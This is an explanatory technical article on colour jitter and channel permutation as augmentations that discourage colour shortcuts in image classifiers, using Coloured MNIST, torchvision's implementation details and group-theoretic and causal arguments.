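# Colour jitter and channel permutation for removing colour shortcuts from image classifiers

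## What is a colour shortcut?

Colour jitter and channel permutation alter the colours of images while a neural network learns to classify them. Colour jitter randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, by new amounts each time the image is used in training. Channel permutation puts the red, green and blue channels of the whole image in one of six possible orders, chosen at random. One reason to use these methods is to discourage colour shortcuts, in which a classifier relies on colour only because it happened to correlate with the right answer in the training images. A classifier that does this fails on images where the correlation does not hold.

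### Training on average error

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers collect images with known labels (the training set). An algorithm then repeatedly compares the classifier's outputs with the labels, calculates an error for each image and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. This is called empirical risk minimisation. Afterwards, the developers measure accuracy on a test set, which they kept out of training.

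Training does not constrain how the classifier gets its answers right. If most cows in a training set stand on grass, detecting grass lowers the average error about as much as detecting cows. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes shortcuts partly to this lack of constraint, since training supplies the label "waterbird" but no description of what makes a bird a waterbird.

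Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on new images from the same source as the training images but badly on images that differ from them in some systematic way. In their toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to classify by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller. Testing only on that arrangement could not have distinguished either rule from one based on shape.

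Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have used the location shortcut. It can still use a colour shortcut, because its filters receive the red, green and blue values at each position and can respond to any mixture of them.

A colour shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from colour, works on the training data, and fails where colour and label are no longer correlated. The correlation may exist in the world, as with cows and green fields, or it may come from how the data was collected, for instance if a camera with a warm colour cast took most of the pictures of one class. Collecting more data in the same way does not reliably help, and Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain many such correlations.

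One remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters each image during training but keeps its label, so the network trains on many versions of the same picture. Each type of alteration assumes that the property it changes does not affect the label. Mirroring a photograph assumes this of left and right, and changing its colours assumes it of colour.

### How a computer stores colour

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The red amounts of all the pixels make up the red channel. These numbers suit screens but poorly match how people describe colours, so software often converts them into hue, saturation and value.

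Value is the largest of the three numbers, V = max(R, G, B). Saturation measures the distance from grey. Paderborn University's page on the model gives it as the gap between the largest and smallest number, divided by the largest: S = (V − min) / V. Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Its formula depends on which channel is largest, and Maeda, in *Is the document of cvtColor(HSV) wrong?*, a bug report on the OpenCV image library, sets out the cases:

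- red largest: H = 60 × (G − B) / (V − min)
- green largest: H = 120 + 60 × (B − R) / (V − min)
- blue largest: H = 240 + 60 × (R − G) / (V − min)

If the result is negative, the software adds 360. A brownish orange pixel with R = 200, G = 100 and B = 50 has a value of 200, a saturation of 150/200 = 0.75, and a hue of 60 × 50/150 = 20°, a third of the way from red to yellow. A grey pixel has equal R, G and B, so its saturation is zero and it has no hue.

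Converting an image to grey uses a different quantity, luma, which is a weighted sum of the three channels. OpenCV's *Color conversions* gives the weights as 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, so the orange pixel has a luma of about 124. Colours with the same value can differ in luma. Pure red and pure green both have a value of 255 and full saturation, but their lumas are 76 and 150.

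### Coloured MNIST

The standard test bed for colour shortcuts uses just those two colours. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a two-way classification task with a colour shortcut of known strength. They built it as follows:

1. Give every image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
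2. Flip a random 25% of these labels. The result is the final label, which both training and scoring use.
3. Assign red to label 1 and green to label 0, then swap the colour in a fixed share of the images. The share is 20% in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set.
4. Paint the digit in its assigned colour.

In the notation of *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), the program colours each digit by multiplying its image by the triple [c, 1 − c, 0], with c = 1 for red and c = 0 for green. This puts the digit in the red or green channel and leaves the blue channel empty. Colouring loses no information about the shape, so a network that ignored colour would still have everything it needs to read the digit. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the task, reports 30,000 images in each training set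 and 10,000 in the test set.

An image is aligned if its colour agrees with the training-set link between colour and label, and conflicting if its colour contradicts that link. Aligned images make up 80% and 90% of the two training sets but only 10% of the test set, and these proportions determine the scores of the simple rules.

| Rule | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
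| Answer from shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Answer from colour alone | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy on any of the sets, even if it reads every digit perfectly, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit and nothing in the picture shows which ones. A classifier that uses only colour reaches 85% on the two training sets combined.

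On this task, a network that combines shape and colour cannot classify fresh images of the same kind more accurately than one that uses colour alone. The two cues indicate different labels in about a third of the training images, and in those colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow colour. Shape can change the classifier's confidence but not its answer. This happens because of the label noise added in step 2. Without that noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, which would give training a reason to favour it. The 2024 survey states the condition more generally, saying that models tend to rely on a shortcut when the features that should matter are noisier than the spurious ones.

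The test set reverses the link between colour and label, which is harsher than removing it. If the test colours were random, a classifier that relied on colour would score 50% and look like one that had learned nothing. Reversing the link pushes its score towards 10%, and a network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 17.1%.

They supplied two training sets because their method compares them. The link between colour and label differs in strength between the sets, but the link between digit and label is equally strong in both, and the method uses that difference to identify which cue to drop. Colour augmentation needs no second training set, but someone has to know beforehand that colour is the cue to remove.

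### Why networks take up colour early

In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a network does better in training by relying on colour. Networks seem to learn colour first even when shape is the better predictor. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, used a version with no flipped labels, in which the digit always predicts the label and colour agrees with the label in only 90% of images. The network still learned colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later.

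Their explanation rests on variance. Treat each image as a long list of pixel values and compute the average image of the whole set, μ. The total variance is the sum of every image's squared distance from μ. Then compute the average red image and the average green image. The share of the variance that colour explains is

Σ N_c ‖μ_c − μ‖² / Σ ‖x_i − μ‖²

where x_i is an image, μ_c is the average image of colour group c, and N_c is the number of images in that group. Putting the two digit groups in place of the two colour groups gives the share for the digits. Li and colleagues obtained 25.43% for colour and 16.61% for digit group.

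The real gap is much wider than those figures suggest. Colour and digit group agree in 90% of the images, so the average image of the low digits is mostly one colour and the average image of the high digits is mostly the other. The difference between the two digit averages therefore retains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the colour difference. Variance scales with the square of the difference, so colour accounts for about 0.8² × 25.43% ≈ 16.3%, which is nearly all of the digit groups' 16.61%. Digit shape adds little because the average of all the 0s to 4s and the average of all the 5s to 9s are both blurred and look fairly similar.

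The neural tangent kernel helps explain why variance decides what a network learns first. A training step that lowers the error on some images also changes the network's output on others, more strongly where the images resemble each other. The kernel is a table of how strongly each pair of images influences each other in this way. Early in training, the outputs change fastest along the table's dominant patterns. Li and colleagues derive a bound on how far those patterns can lie from the main directions of variance in the raw pixels. They also plotted the images along the two directions of largest variance and found that these mostly preserve colour, both in the raw pixels and after the kernel transformation. The contrast between red and green is therefore the easiest one for the network to fit.

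The derivation assumes a fully connected network with random starting weights, images that have been centred and scaled to equal length, and an approximation to the kernel of a two-layer network. The bound loosens as the number of images grows and as the most similar pair becomes more alike. It probably guarantees very little for thousands of handwritten digits, many of them near copies of one another, so the plots are better evidence. The analysis of later training assumes that every image has exactly one correct feature and one shortcut, and that separate parts of the network already handle each. Photographs don't meet these assumptions. Their lighting and background also vary, so colour may not contribute the most variance.

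A network that learns to use colour early in training may also stop using it later. When Li and colleagues updated the weights on small batches of 128 images, the network's internal features ended up separating the digit groups and mixing the colours. When they used the whole training set for every update, the features continued to separate the colours. But the labels in these experiments contained no noise, so a network could lower its error by switching from colour to shape. Switching brings no comparable gain in the 2019 version of the task.

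### When colour belongs to the object

In Coloured MNIST, colour has nothing to do with what the digit is, so a classifier loses nothing useful by ignoring it. In many real tasks, however, colour helps identify the object. It is much of the difference between a lemon and a lime, and it helps identify many flowers and birds wherever they appear. This is called informative colour, and a rule that uses it is not a shortcut.

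The pixels alone do not show whether colour is a shortcut. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes variants of Coloured MNIST in which colour is the stable cue and the digit is the unreliable one. A red 7 looks the same in either version, and the only difference is how colour and digit relate to the label across datasets. Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the classifier's purpose. The 2024 survey gives the example of sorting landbirds from waterbirds, where the background is spurious because the task is to judge the bird. A classifier that sorted the same photographs by habitat would need the background and could ignore the bird.

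In that example, the same image contains both useful and misleading colour. The plumage helps to identify the bird, while the blue or green background was only correlated with the label in the training set. Colour jitter and channel permutation act on the whole image, so they alter both. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) acknowledge that an augmentation may damage features that belong to the label, but argue that it can still help if weakening the false link improves performance more than the damage reduces it. Whether it helps depends on how much of the useful information is in the colour, which varies between datasets.

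Colour augmentation is meant to make colour useless for predicting the label during training, so that the network can lower its average error only by using something else in the image.

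## What do colour jitter and channel permutation do to an image?

Both operations make a random draw that determines a formula, then apply that formula to every pixel. Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, write such an operation as t(x, u), where x is the image and u is the draw. For colour jitter, u is four numbers (one each for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) and the order of the four steps. For channel permutation, u is one of the six channel orders.

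### The four steps of colour jitter

Torchvision is the image library for PyTorch, a common toolkit for building neural networks. The formulas below follow PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*. In them, x stands for each of a pixel's red, green and blue values in turn, f is the random factor for the step, and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 255 with 255.

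- **Brightness:** x′ = clip(f · x)
- **Contrast:** x′ = clip(f · x + (1 − f) · m), where m is the average luma of the whole image
- **Saturation:** x′ = clip(f · x + (1 − f) · L), where L is the luma of that pixel
- **Hue:** h′ = h + 360° × f, wrapping round at 360°, with saturation and value unchanged

In the first three steps, a factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor of 0 gives a black image in the brightness step, a uniform grey one in the contrast step and a greyscale one in the saturation step. Factors between 0 and 1 mix the original image with that extreme, and factors above 1 move it further away from the extreme. In the hue step, a factor of 0 changes nothing, and 0.5 or −0.5 turns every colour into its complement, the colour opposite it on the colour circle.

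The brownish orange pixel from the previous section, (200, 100, 50), shows what each step does. The contrast row assumes an image with an average luma of 100.

| Step | Result | Hue | Saturation | Luma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (200, 100, 50) | 20° | 0.75 | 124 |
| Brightness, f = 0.5 | (100, 50, 25) | 20° | 0.75 | 62 |
| Contrast, f = 0.5 | (150, 100, 75) | 20° | 0.50 | 112 |
| Saturation, f = 0.5 | (162, 112, 87) | 20° | 0.46 | 124 |
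| Hue, f = 0.1 | (200, 190, 50) | 56° | 0.75 | 177 |

Only the hue step of colour jitter changes hue. Hue depends on the differences between channels, divided by the largest difference. The other three steps multiply every difference by f, which cancels in that division. Contrast and saturation also add the same amount to each channel, which cancels when one channel is subtracted from another. With the hue range set to zero, jitter can therefore make an image lighter, darker, duller or more vivid, but an orange object stays orange unless clipping changes its hue.

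The saturation step blends each pixel with grey and holds its luma constant, which differs from multiplying the saturation in the hue, saturation, value (HSV) model. A factor of 0.5 took the orange pixel's HSV saturation from 0.75 to 0.46 rather than 0.375, because the blending also lowered the largest channel from 200 to 162. Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, has a saturation function that works directly on an HSV image.

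### How the program draws the factors

A developer using torchvision's ColorJitter chooses one number per step, and the program draws the factor uniformly from a range around the neutral value. For brightness, contrast and saturation, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color* gives the range for a setting a as

max(0, 1 − a) to 1 + a

A setting of 0.4 therefore allows factors from 0.6 to 1.4, and a setting of 1.5 allows 0 to 2.5. For hue, the range is −a to a, and a cannot exceed 0.5. These values are fractions of a full circle, so a setting of 0.1 allows turns of up to 36° in either direction, and 0.5 makes every turn equally likely. The developer can also set both ends of a range directly, for example to allow darkening but not brightening.

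All four steps are off by default, so ColorJitter without settings leaves the image unchanged. "We used colour jitter" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment, because it could mean small changes in brightness or random shifts to any hue.

The program also shuffles the four steps into one of 24 orders, each equally likely, every time it processes an image.

### Clipping and the order of the steps

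In torchvision the brightness, contrast and saturation steps each clip their own output. The hue step has nothing to clip, because it keeps the largest and smallest channel values and only changes which channels hold them and where the middle one lies. (The code does contain limits at this point, but they cannot affect a valid image beyond rounding.)

Clipping can change the hue even when the hue range is zero. Multiplying the orange pixel by 1.5 gives (300, 150, 75), which becomes (255, 150, 75). Only the red channel loses value, by 45 units, so the hue moves from 20° to 25° and the saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.71. At a factor of 1.8, the hue reaches about 33°. A saturation factor of 2 gives (276, 76, −24), which exceeds the limits at both ends and becomes (255, 76, 0), with full saturation and a hue of 18°. These shifts are modest and affect only bright or vivid pixels.

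Clipping is also one of two reasons the order of the steps matters. Suppose the program multiplies brightness by 1.5 and halves the saturation. The orange pixel ends as (213, 161, 123) if brightness comes first and (243, 168, 130) if saturation comes first. If the program clipped only once, at the end, both orders would give (243, 168, 130).

The order of the steps also matters because rotating the hue changes the luma, which the contrast and saturation steps use. Halving the saturation and then rotating the hue by 120° gives (87, 162, 112). The reverse order gives (96, 171, 121), which has almost the same hue but is lighter. Without clipping or rounding, the brightness, contrast and saturation steps would give the same result in any order.

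Libraries implement colour jitter differently. For images in the format of Pillow, a standard Python imaging library, torchvision uses Pillow's own functions to adjust brightness, contrast and saturation, as Debian's copy of *functional_pil.py* shows. Albumentations, another augmentation library, uses OpenCV. According to *icevision_ColorJitter*, a documentation page for an R interface to Albumentations, Albumentations' results differ slightly from torchvision's because Pillow and OpenCV convert to hue, saturation and value by different formulas and treat out-of-range values differently. The R interface also has defaults where torchvision has none, with each of the four settings at 0.2 and a 50% chance of jittering an image.

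### The SimCLR recipe

One set of strengths comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Their method, SimCLR, trains a network without labels by making it match two altered versions of the same photograph. They scale all the colour changes with one strength parameter, s, which is 1 by default:

1. With probability 0.8, jitter the image, with settings of 0.8s for brightness, contrast and saturation and 0.2s for hue.
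2. With probability 0.2, turn the image grey, whether or not step 1 changed it.

At s = 1, the contrast and saturation factors range from 0.2 to 1.8 and the hue shifts by up to 72° in either direction, enough to take pure red just past yellow but not as far as green. Jitter and greyscale conversion are applied independently, so 20% of images become grey, 64% have altered colours and 16% keep their original colours. Chen and colleagues also tested strengths of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. At 1/8, the hue shifts by at most 9°, and contrast and saturation change by at most 10%.

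Chen and colleagues' published recipe is written for TensorFlow, so copying its four numbers into torchvision gives a similar augmentation but not the same one. The recipe applies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in that fixed order, although Chen and colleagues note that the order can be shuffled, and it adds an explicit clip after the last step. Its brightness step adds a random amount to every channel, up to 0.8 of the full range at s = 1, whereas torchvision multiplies. Adding 40 to each channel of the orange pixel gives (240, 140, 90), which keeps the hue but lowers the saturation from 0.75 to 0.625. Multiplying would have left the saturation unchanged.

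### The six channel orders

Channel permutation needs no strengths, because it only moves values between channels. In the table below, the three letters of each permutation name the old channels that fill the new red, green and blue channels, in that order. For example, BRG puts the old blue values in the red channel, the old red values in green and the old green values in blue.

| Order | Change | Orange pixel becomes | Hue h becomes | New hue | Luma |
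|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | none | (200, 100, 50) | h | 20° | 124 |
| BRG | cyclic | (50, 200, 100) | h + 120° | 140° | 144 |
| GBR | cyclic | (100, 50, 200) | h − 120° | 260° | 82 |
| GRB | red and green swap | (100, 200, 50) | 120° − h | 100° | 153 |
| RBG | green and blue swap | (200, 50, 100) | 360° − h | 340° | 101 |
| BGR | red and blue swap | (50, 100, 200) | 240° − h | 220° | 96 |

Saturation stays at 0.75 and value at 200 in every row because both depend only on the largest and smallest of the three numbers, which reordering doesn't change.

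The hue rules follow from the formulas in the previous section. If a pixel's largest channel is red, its hue is h = 60 × (G − B) / (V − min). The order BRG moves the old red into the green channel, so the new hue comes from the formula for a pixel with green largest, which is 120 + 60 × (new blue − new red) / (V − min). The new blue is the old G and the new red is the old B, so the new hue is 120 + 60 × (G − B) / (V − min), or h + 120. Swapping red and green also makes green the largest channel, but the new blue is the old B and the new red is the old G, so the fraction changes sign and the new hue is 120 − h. Starting from a pixel with green or blue largest gives the same rules, up to a full turn of 360°.

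The two cyclic orders therefore rotate the colour circle by a third of a turn, one in each direction, and the three swaps reflect it. Each reflection preserves two opposite hues. Swapping red and green preserves yellow and blue, swapping green and blue preserves red and cyan, and swapping red and blue preserves green and magenta.

A cyclic reordering of the channels has the same effect as a hue step with a factor of 1/3 or −1/3, apart from rounding. Colour jitter can produce it only if its hue setting is at least 1/3, so the SimCLR recipe cannot. No hue step can reproduce a swap of two channels on an image that contains several hues. For example, swapping the red and green channels in a picture of a red, a yellow and a green ball exchanges the colours of the red and green balls and leaves the yellow ball unchanged. A hue step cannot do this because it shifts every hue by the same amount.

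Channel permutation offers very few alternative colours. It can move a hue to at most five other places on the hue circle, and a pure red pixel can become only pure red, green or blue, each with probability 1/3. Grey pixels don't change, because their three channel values are equal. The hue and saturation steps of colour jitter don't change them either, but the brightness and contrast steps can.

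Luma does change, ranging from 82 to 153 in the table, because green counts for more than half of it and blue for about a ninth. The pixel is lightest when the largest number is in green and the smallest in blue, and darkest when the smallest is in green and the largest in blue. Permuting the channels can therefore reverse which of two objects looks lighter in a black-and-white print of the image.

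### How often the order changes

PyTorch's *RandomChannelPermutation* has no settings. It picks one of the six possible channel orders with equal probability. One of these is the original order, so one image in six keeps its colours. Albumentations' equivalent, *ChannelShuffle*, picks from the same six orders but by default runs on only half of the images, so about 58% keep their colours (half of them, plus a sixth of the other half).

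Torchvision also has a transform, RandomPhotometricDistort, that combines the two operations. PyTorch attributes its design to SSD, a system for detecting objects in photographs. The transform applies each of the four jitter steps with probability 0.5, then permutes the channels with probability 0.5. Its default brightness and hue jitter is much gentler than SimCLR's, with brightness factors from 0.875 to 1.125 and hue rotations of at most 18°. Contrast and saturation factors range from 0.5 to 1.5. The permutation causes nearly all of the large changes in hue.

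For the two cyclic orders, the description of PyTorch's *permute_channels* is the reverse of what the published code does, so developers who want a fixed order should check the direction. The list [2, 0, 1] should produce GBR according to the description, but the code produces BRG. The mismatch doesn't affect swaps, which are their own reverse, or uniform random draws, which contain both cyclic orders equally often.

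### Random greyscale and repeated channels

Random greyscale replaces all three channels of each pixel with the pixel's luma, so the orange pixel becomes (124, 124, 124). The image still has three channels, so the network can process it without modification. PyTorch applies random greyscale with a default probability of 0.1, half the probability used in SimCLR.

Converting an image to greyscale has the same result as a saturation step with a factor of 0. A factor drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never exactly 0, and SimCLR's range goes no lower than 0.2. Without a separate greyscale step, nearly every coloured image would keep some of its hue.

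A wider family of operations lets a channel appear more than once. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Reliable Robotic Monitoring of Fruit Anomalies* (Choi, Would and colleagues, 2022) fills each of the three positions with any of the three original channels, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences. Six of these are the permutations. Three copy a single channel into every position and produce a grey image; RRR turns the orange pixel into (200, 200, 200) and BBB into (50, 50, 50). The other 18 repeat one channel and omit another.

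Those 18 sequences destroy more colour information than any permutation, since a permutation is reversible. When two channels hold identical numbers, a pixel can only be grey or have one of six hues: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue or magenta. BBR turns the orange pixel into (50, 50, 200), which is blue. It would turn any other pixel with more red than blue into the same hue, and only the lightness and vividness would vary.

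Choi and colleagues used this scheme to make a network more sensitive to colour. They wanted to find diseased strawberries but had only pictures of healthy ones to train on, so they trained the network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. This meant excluding the sequence that changes nothing, which left 26. The alteration determined each image's label, whereas altered images keep their original labels when a classifier is trained to ignore colour. The effect of recolouring on a network therefore depends on how the recoloured images are labelled as well as on how their pixels change.

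### One draw for the whole image

Each of these operations uses one random draw for the whole image, so two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. This is also true of the contrast step, which uses other pixels only to compute the image's average luma, and that average is the same for every pixel.

The hue step rotates all hues by the same angle, so two colours 90° apart on the hue circle stay 90° apart. Cyclic channel orders do the same, while swaps keep the size of the angle but reverse its direction. A bird and the sky behind it both change colour but keep their difference in hue, unless the saturation step, clipping or greyscale removes it. A shortcut that relies on this difference can therefore survive.

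Developers usually want a new random draw for each image, but they can accidentally apply one draw to a whole batch. A torchvision transform can take a batch in one call, but it makes only one set of draws per call, so every image gets the same treatment. In a batch of red and green digits, a shared hue shift of 120° would turn the red digits green and the green digits blue, and colour would still separate the two groups within the batch. Applying the transform to each image before forming the batch avoids this. Kornia's transforms work on batches, and their same_on_batch option controls whether the images share a draw.

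Many developers rescale pixel values to centre on zero, which makes some of them negative. Colour jitter has to run before this rescaling, because its hue step converts the image to hue, saturation and value, and PyTorch warns that this conversion does not work with negative values.

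## Why does training on random colours make a network ignore colour?

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the original images. Training with colour augmentation minimises the average error on recoloured versions of them. Write x_i for image i, y_i for its label, f for the network, ℓ for the error on a single image and g for a random recolouring. The quantity to minimise is

(1/n) Σ_i E_g[ ℓ(f(g x_i), y_i) ]

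where n is the number of images and E_g is the average over all the recolourings that the program might draw. The recolouring changes x_i but not y_i. A red 7 with label 1 can therefore become a green or a blue 7, still with label 1, and the network has to get all of them right.

At each training step, the program draws one recolouring per image and updates the weights on the result, instead of computing the inner average. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that each of these updates equals the update for the full formula plus random noise with a mean of zero.

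### The best answer is the same for every colouring

A set of transformations is a group if it includes one that changes nothing, any two members applied in succession give a member, and every member can be undone by a member. The six channel orders form the group S₃, the permutations of three things. Hue rotations form the group SO(2), the rotations of a circle, as Ilse and colleagues note. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Under channel permutation, an orbit contains at most six images, and under hue rotation it is a closed loop with one image for each angle.

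If the program draws g uniformly from a group, the best prediction is the same for every image in an orbit. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let X be a random training image, Y its label and X′ = gX the recoloured image that the network receives.
2. Pick any fixed recolouring h from the group. Then hX′ = (hg)X.
3. Since g is uniform over the group, hg is uniform too, because multiplying by h only reshuffles the members. The pair (hX′, Y) therefore has the same distribution as (X′, Y).
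4. It follows that P(Y = y | X′ = x) = P(Y = y | X′ = hx) for every image x and label y.

With the usual error measure for classifiers, a network reaches the lowest average error by outputting exactly these probabilities. A network that gives different probabilities for two colourings of the same picture therefore has a higher average training error than it could.

In Coloured MNIST, three quarters of the 7s have label 1, and colour matches the label in 85% of the combined training images, with red corresponding to label 1. The probability that a red 7 has label 1 is therefore 0.75 × 0.85 / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), or about 94%. Channel permutation makes each digit red, green or blue with equal probability, whatever its original colour, so colour no longer helps predict the label and the probability for a red 7 falls to 75%.

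| Image | Probability of label 1, original colours | Probability of label 1, channels permuted |
|---|---|---|
| Red 7 | 94% | 75% |
| Green 7 | 35% | 75% |
| Blue 7 | does not occur | 75% |

Permuting the channels therefore changes the best answer for a green 7 from 0 to 1.

The proof holds even if colour and label are related in the original data. Much of the theory of augmentation, by contrast, assumes that a transformed image with its label is as likely to occur as the original. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that when this assumption holds, averaging over the group of transformations reduces the variance of estimates without changing their mean. When it holds only approximately, averaging also introduces a bias. A training set with a colour shortcut violates the assumption badly, but here the developer wants the bias. On Coloured MNIST, it lowers the best attainable training accuracy from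 85% to 75% and yields a rule that doesn't depend on colour.

The proof requires uniform draws from a whole group, which colour jitter often doesn't provide. SimCLR's default hue step turns hues by at most 72° in either direction. These turns don't form a group, since two turns of 50° make one of 100°. On Coloured MNIST, this step gives red digits hues from −72° to 72° and green digits hues from 48° to 192°. The ranges overlap only between 48° and 72°, a sixth of each, so the new hue still reveals the original colour in five cases out of six. The brightness, contrast and saturation steps don't form groups either, because clipping irreversibly destroys information. Greyscale conversion is also irreversible, but it removes hue directly, so it doesn't require an argument about orbits.

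### When recolouring imitates an intervention

The orbit argument shows what colour augmentation does to the best predictor, but not whether that predictor is good. Ilse and colleagues address this question with a causal model in which an image is generated as x = F(h_d, h_y). Here h_d stands for features that come from the circumstances of the picture, such as the colours of the landscape, and h_y for features that come from the label, such as the animal's shape. A hidden common cause can link the two. For example, if a photographer works in Switzerland, both cows and green pastures become more likely.

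An intervention on h_d would break this link, but someone would have to carry it out in the world, by moving a cow to a desert or sand to a pasture. Ilse and colleagues argue that augmentation can stand in for the intervention when

aug(F(h_d, h_y)) = F(do(h_d), h_y)

The left side is the recoloured image, and the right side is the image the same process would have produced with different colours and everything else unchanged. The notation do(h_d) means replacing h_d from outside the process, in this case with a random value. Giving every image the same fixed colours would also break the link, but the program would first have to identify which colours in each image came from its circumstances.

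Coloured MNIST meets the condition exactly, because turning a red digit's hue by 120° gives the same pixels as painting it green in the first place. It is an awkward example in another respect. Ilse and colleagues recommend augmenting only features that the label does not cause, yet in this task the program chooses the colour from the label. They acknowledge that the causal diagram differs from their general one and argue that an intervention on colour still removes the false link.​

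Deciding whether to augment colour therefore requires judging whether the link between colour and label will hold on future images, which a causal diagram alone does not show.

The condition fails when the recolouring also alters what the label contributes. Ilse and colleagues give a linear version in which the image is a sum of the two contributions and the augmentation permutes its entries. The condition then holds if the permutation leaves the label's contribution unchanged. For a single pixel, suppose a camera adds a colour cast of (60, 20, 0) to the object's own colour:

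- **A grey object, (50, 50, 50):** The pixel is (110, 70, 50). The channel order BRG turns it into (50, 110, 70), which is the same object under a cast of (0, 60, 20). The condition holds.
- **A brown object, (80, 40, 20):** The pixel is (140, 60, 20), and BRG turns it into (20, 140, 60). To get this from the same object, the camera would have to add −60 units of red, which no cast can do. The condition fails, because the permutation has changed the object's colour along with the cast.

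The hue step fails differently when the nuisance is lighting. An orange lamp tints a white wall orange, but the hue step leaves white and grey pixels unchanged, so it imitates repainting the coloured things in a scene better than it imitates changing the lamp.

Augmentation can still help when it misses some spurious features or damages some useful ones. Ilse and colleagues tested this with linear regression on simulated data, using five spurious features, linked to the target only by a hidden common cause, and five useful features, caused by the target. Adding strong random noise to all five spurious features during training gave the same test error as leaving them out. Adding noise to the useful features raised the error. But as long as the noise covered at least three of the five spurious features, the error stayed lower than without augmentation, even when some useful features were damaged.

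They also object to the common description of augmentations as "label-preserving". An upside-down dog is still a dog, but random rotation hurt their classifier on pictures of animals and people, probably because the subjects are usually upright. Similarly, a blue lemon may still be labelled "lemon", but recolouring it removes evidence the classifier could have used.

### Learned invariance can stop at the training data

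The orbit argument describes the best predictor on recoloured training images, but training may not find it. Even a network that does find it may not ignore colour on other kinds of image. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, stress that augmentation rewards low average error rather than invariance. They prove that a linear model becomes invariant if the group acts linearly, the error measure is strictly convex and training reaches the minimum, but neural networks don't meet these conditions.

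They demonstrated this by training fully connected networks on either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with the training images rotated by multiples of 90°. They then measured how much a network's output varied over the four rotations of a test image. The variation became small for images from the dataset the network had trained on. But as the digit network trained, its output varied less across rotations of digits and more across rotations of clothes.

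By analogy, a network trained on recoloured digits might still respond to the colour of a shirt. Equal weights for red, green and blue in its first layer would prevent this by making it invariant to channel order on all images. But training on rotated digits did not produce the similar solution of equal weights for the four pixel positions that quarter turns exchange. It is therefore safer to recolour the kind of images that the classifier will be used on.

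### Building the invariance in

A developer can also guarantee the invariance by averaging the network's outputs over the group. For channel permutation, the averaged network is

f°(x) = (1/6) Σ_g f(gx)

Permuting the colour channels of x only reorders the six terms, so the sum stays the same for any image, including kinds absent from training. This takes six runs of the network per image. Hue rotation has infinitely many angles, so a program can only average over a sample of them, which makes the invariance approximate. Lyle and colleagues prove that, for convex error measures, averaging the outputs gives an average error no higher than augmentation gives for the same network. In one of their experiments on clothing images, though, the network with exact averaging overfitted, meaning it fitted its training images at the expense of new ones.

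Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, build the invariance into the weights instead. They write each transformation as a matrix T and average the matrices over the group:

T̄ = (1/|G|) Σ_T T

A filter with weights w gives the same output under every colour transformation in the group exactly when wᵀT̄ = wᵀ, where T̄ is the average of those transformations. For channel permutation, this means the filter must have equal red, green and blue weights at each position, so only nine of the 27 weights in a 3 × 3 filter can vary freely.

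This is a stronger restriction than invariance to channel order requires. Filters with equal weights respond only to the sum R + G + B at each pixel, so a network made of them treats the image as greyscale. It cannot detect an edge between pure red and pure blue, because they have the same sum. Permuting the channels of the whole image preserves both that edge and saturation, so a network that learned its invariance from augmentation can still use them. Mouli and Ribeiro's method drops the restriction if the training data contradict the invariance.

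They also prove that invariance to a group can be weaker than the invariance a developer wants. A network is group-invariant if transforming the finished image leaves its output unchanged. It is counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same had the process that made the image used a different irrelevant transformation, possibly at an earlier stage. Counterfactual invariance implies group invariance, but not vice versa.

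In the counterexample, a classifier has to label a picture of a rod as upright or flat. The label depends on the rod's rotation, not its sideways position. Suppose the network adds up the pixels in the middle row. A sideways shift that wraps round at the edges leaves this sum unchanged, so the network is invariant to such shifts. The sum also separates the classes in the training pictures, where the rod is centred, because a flat rod fills much more of the middle row than an upright one. But if the upright rod is shifted sideways before it is turned flat, the quarter turn converts the sideways shift into a vertical one. The rod then leaves the middle row, and the sum changes.

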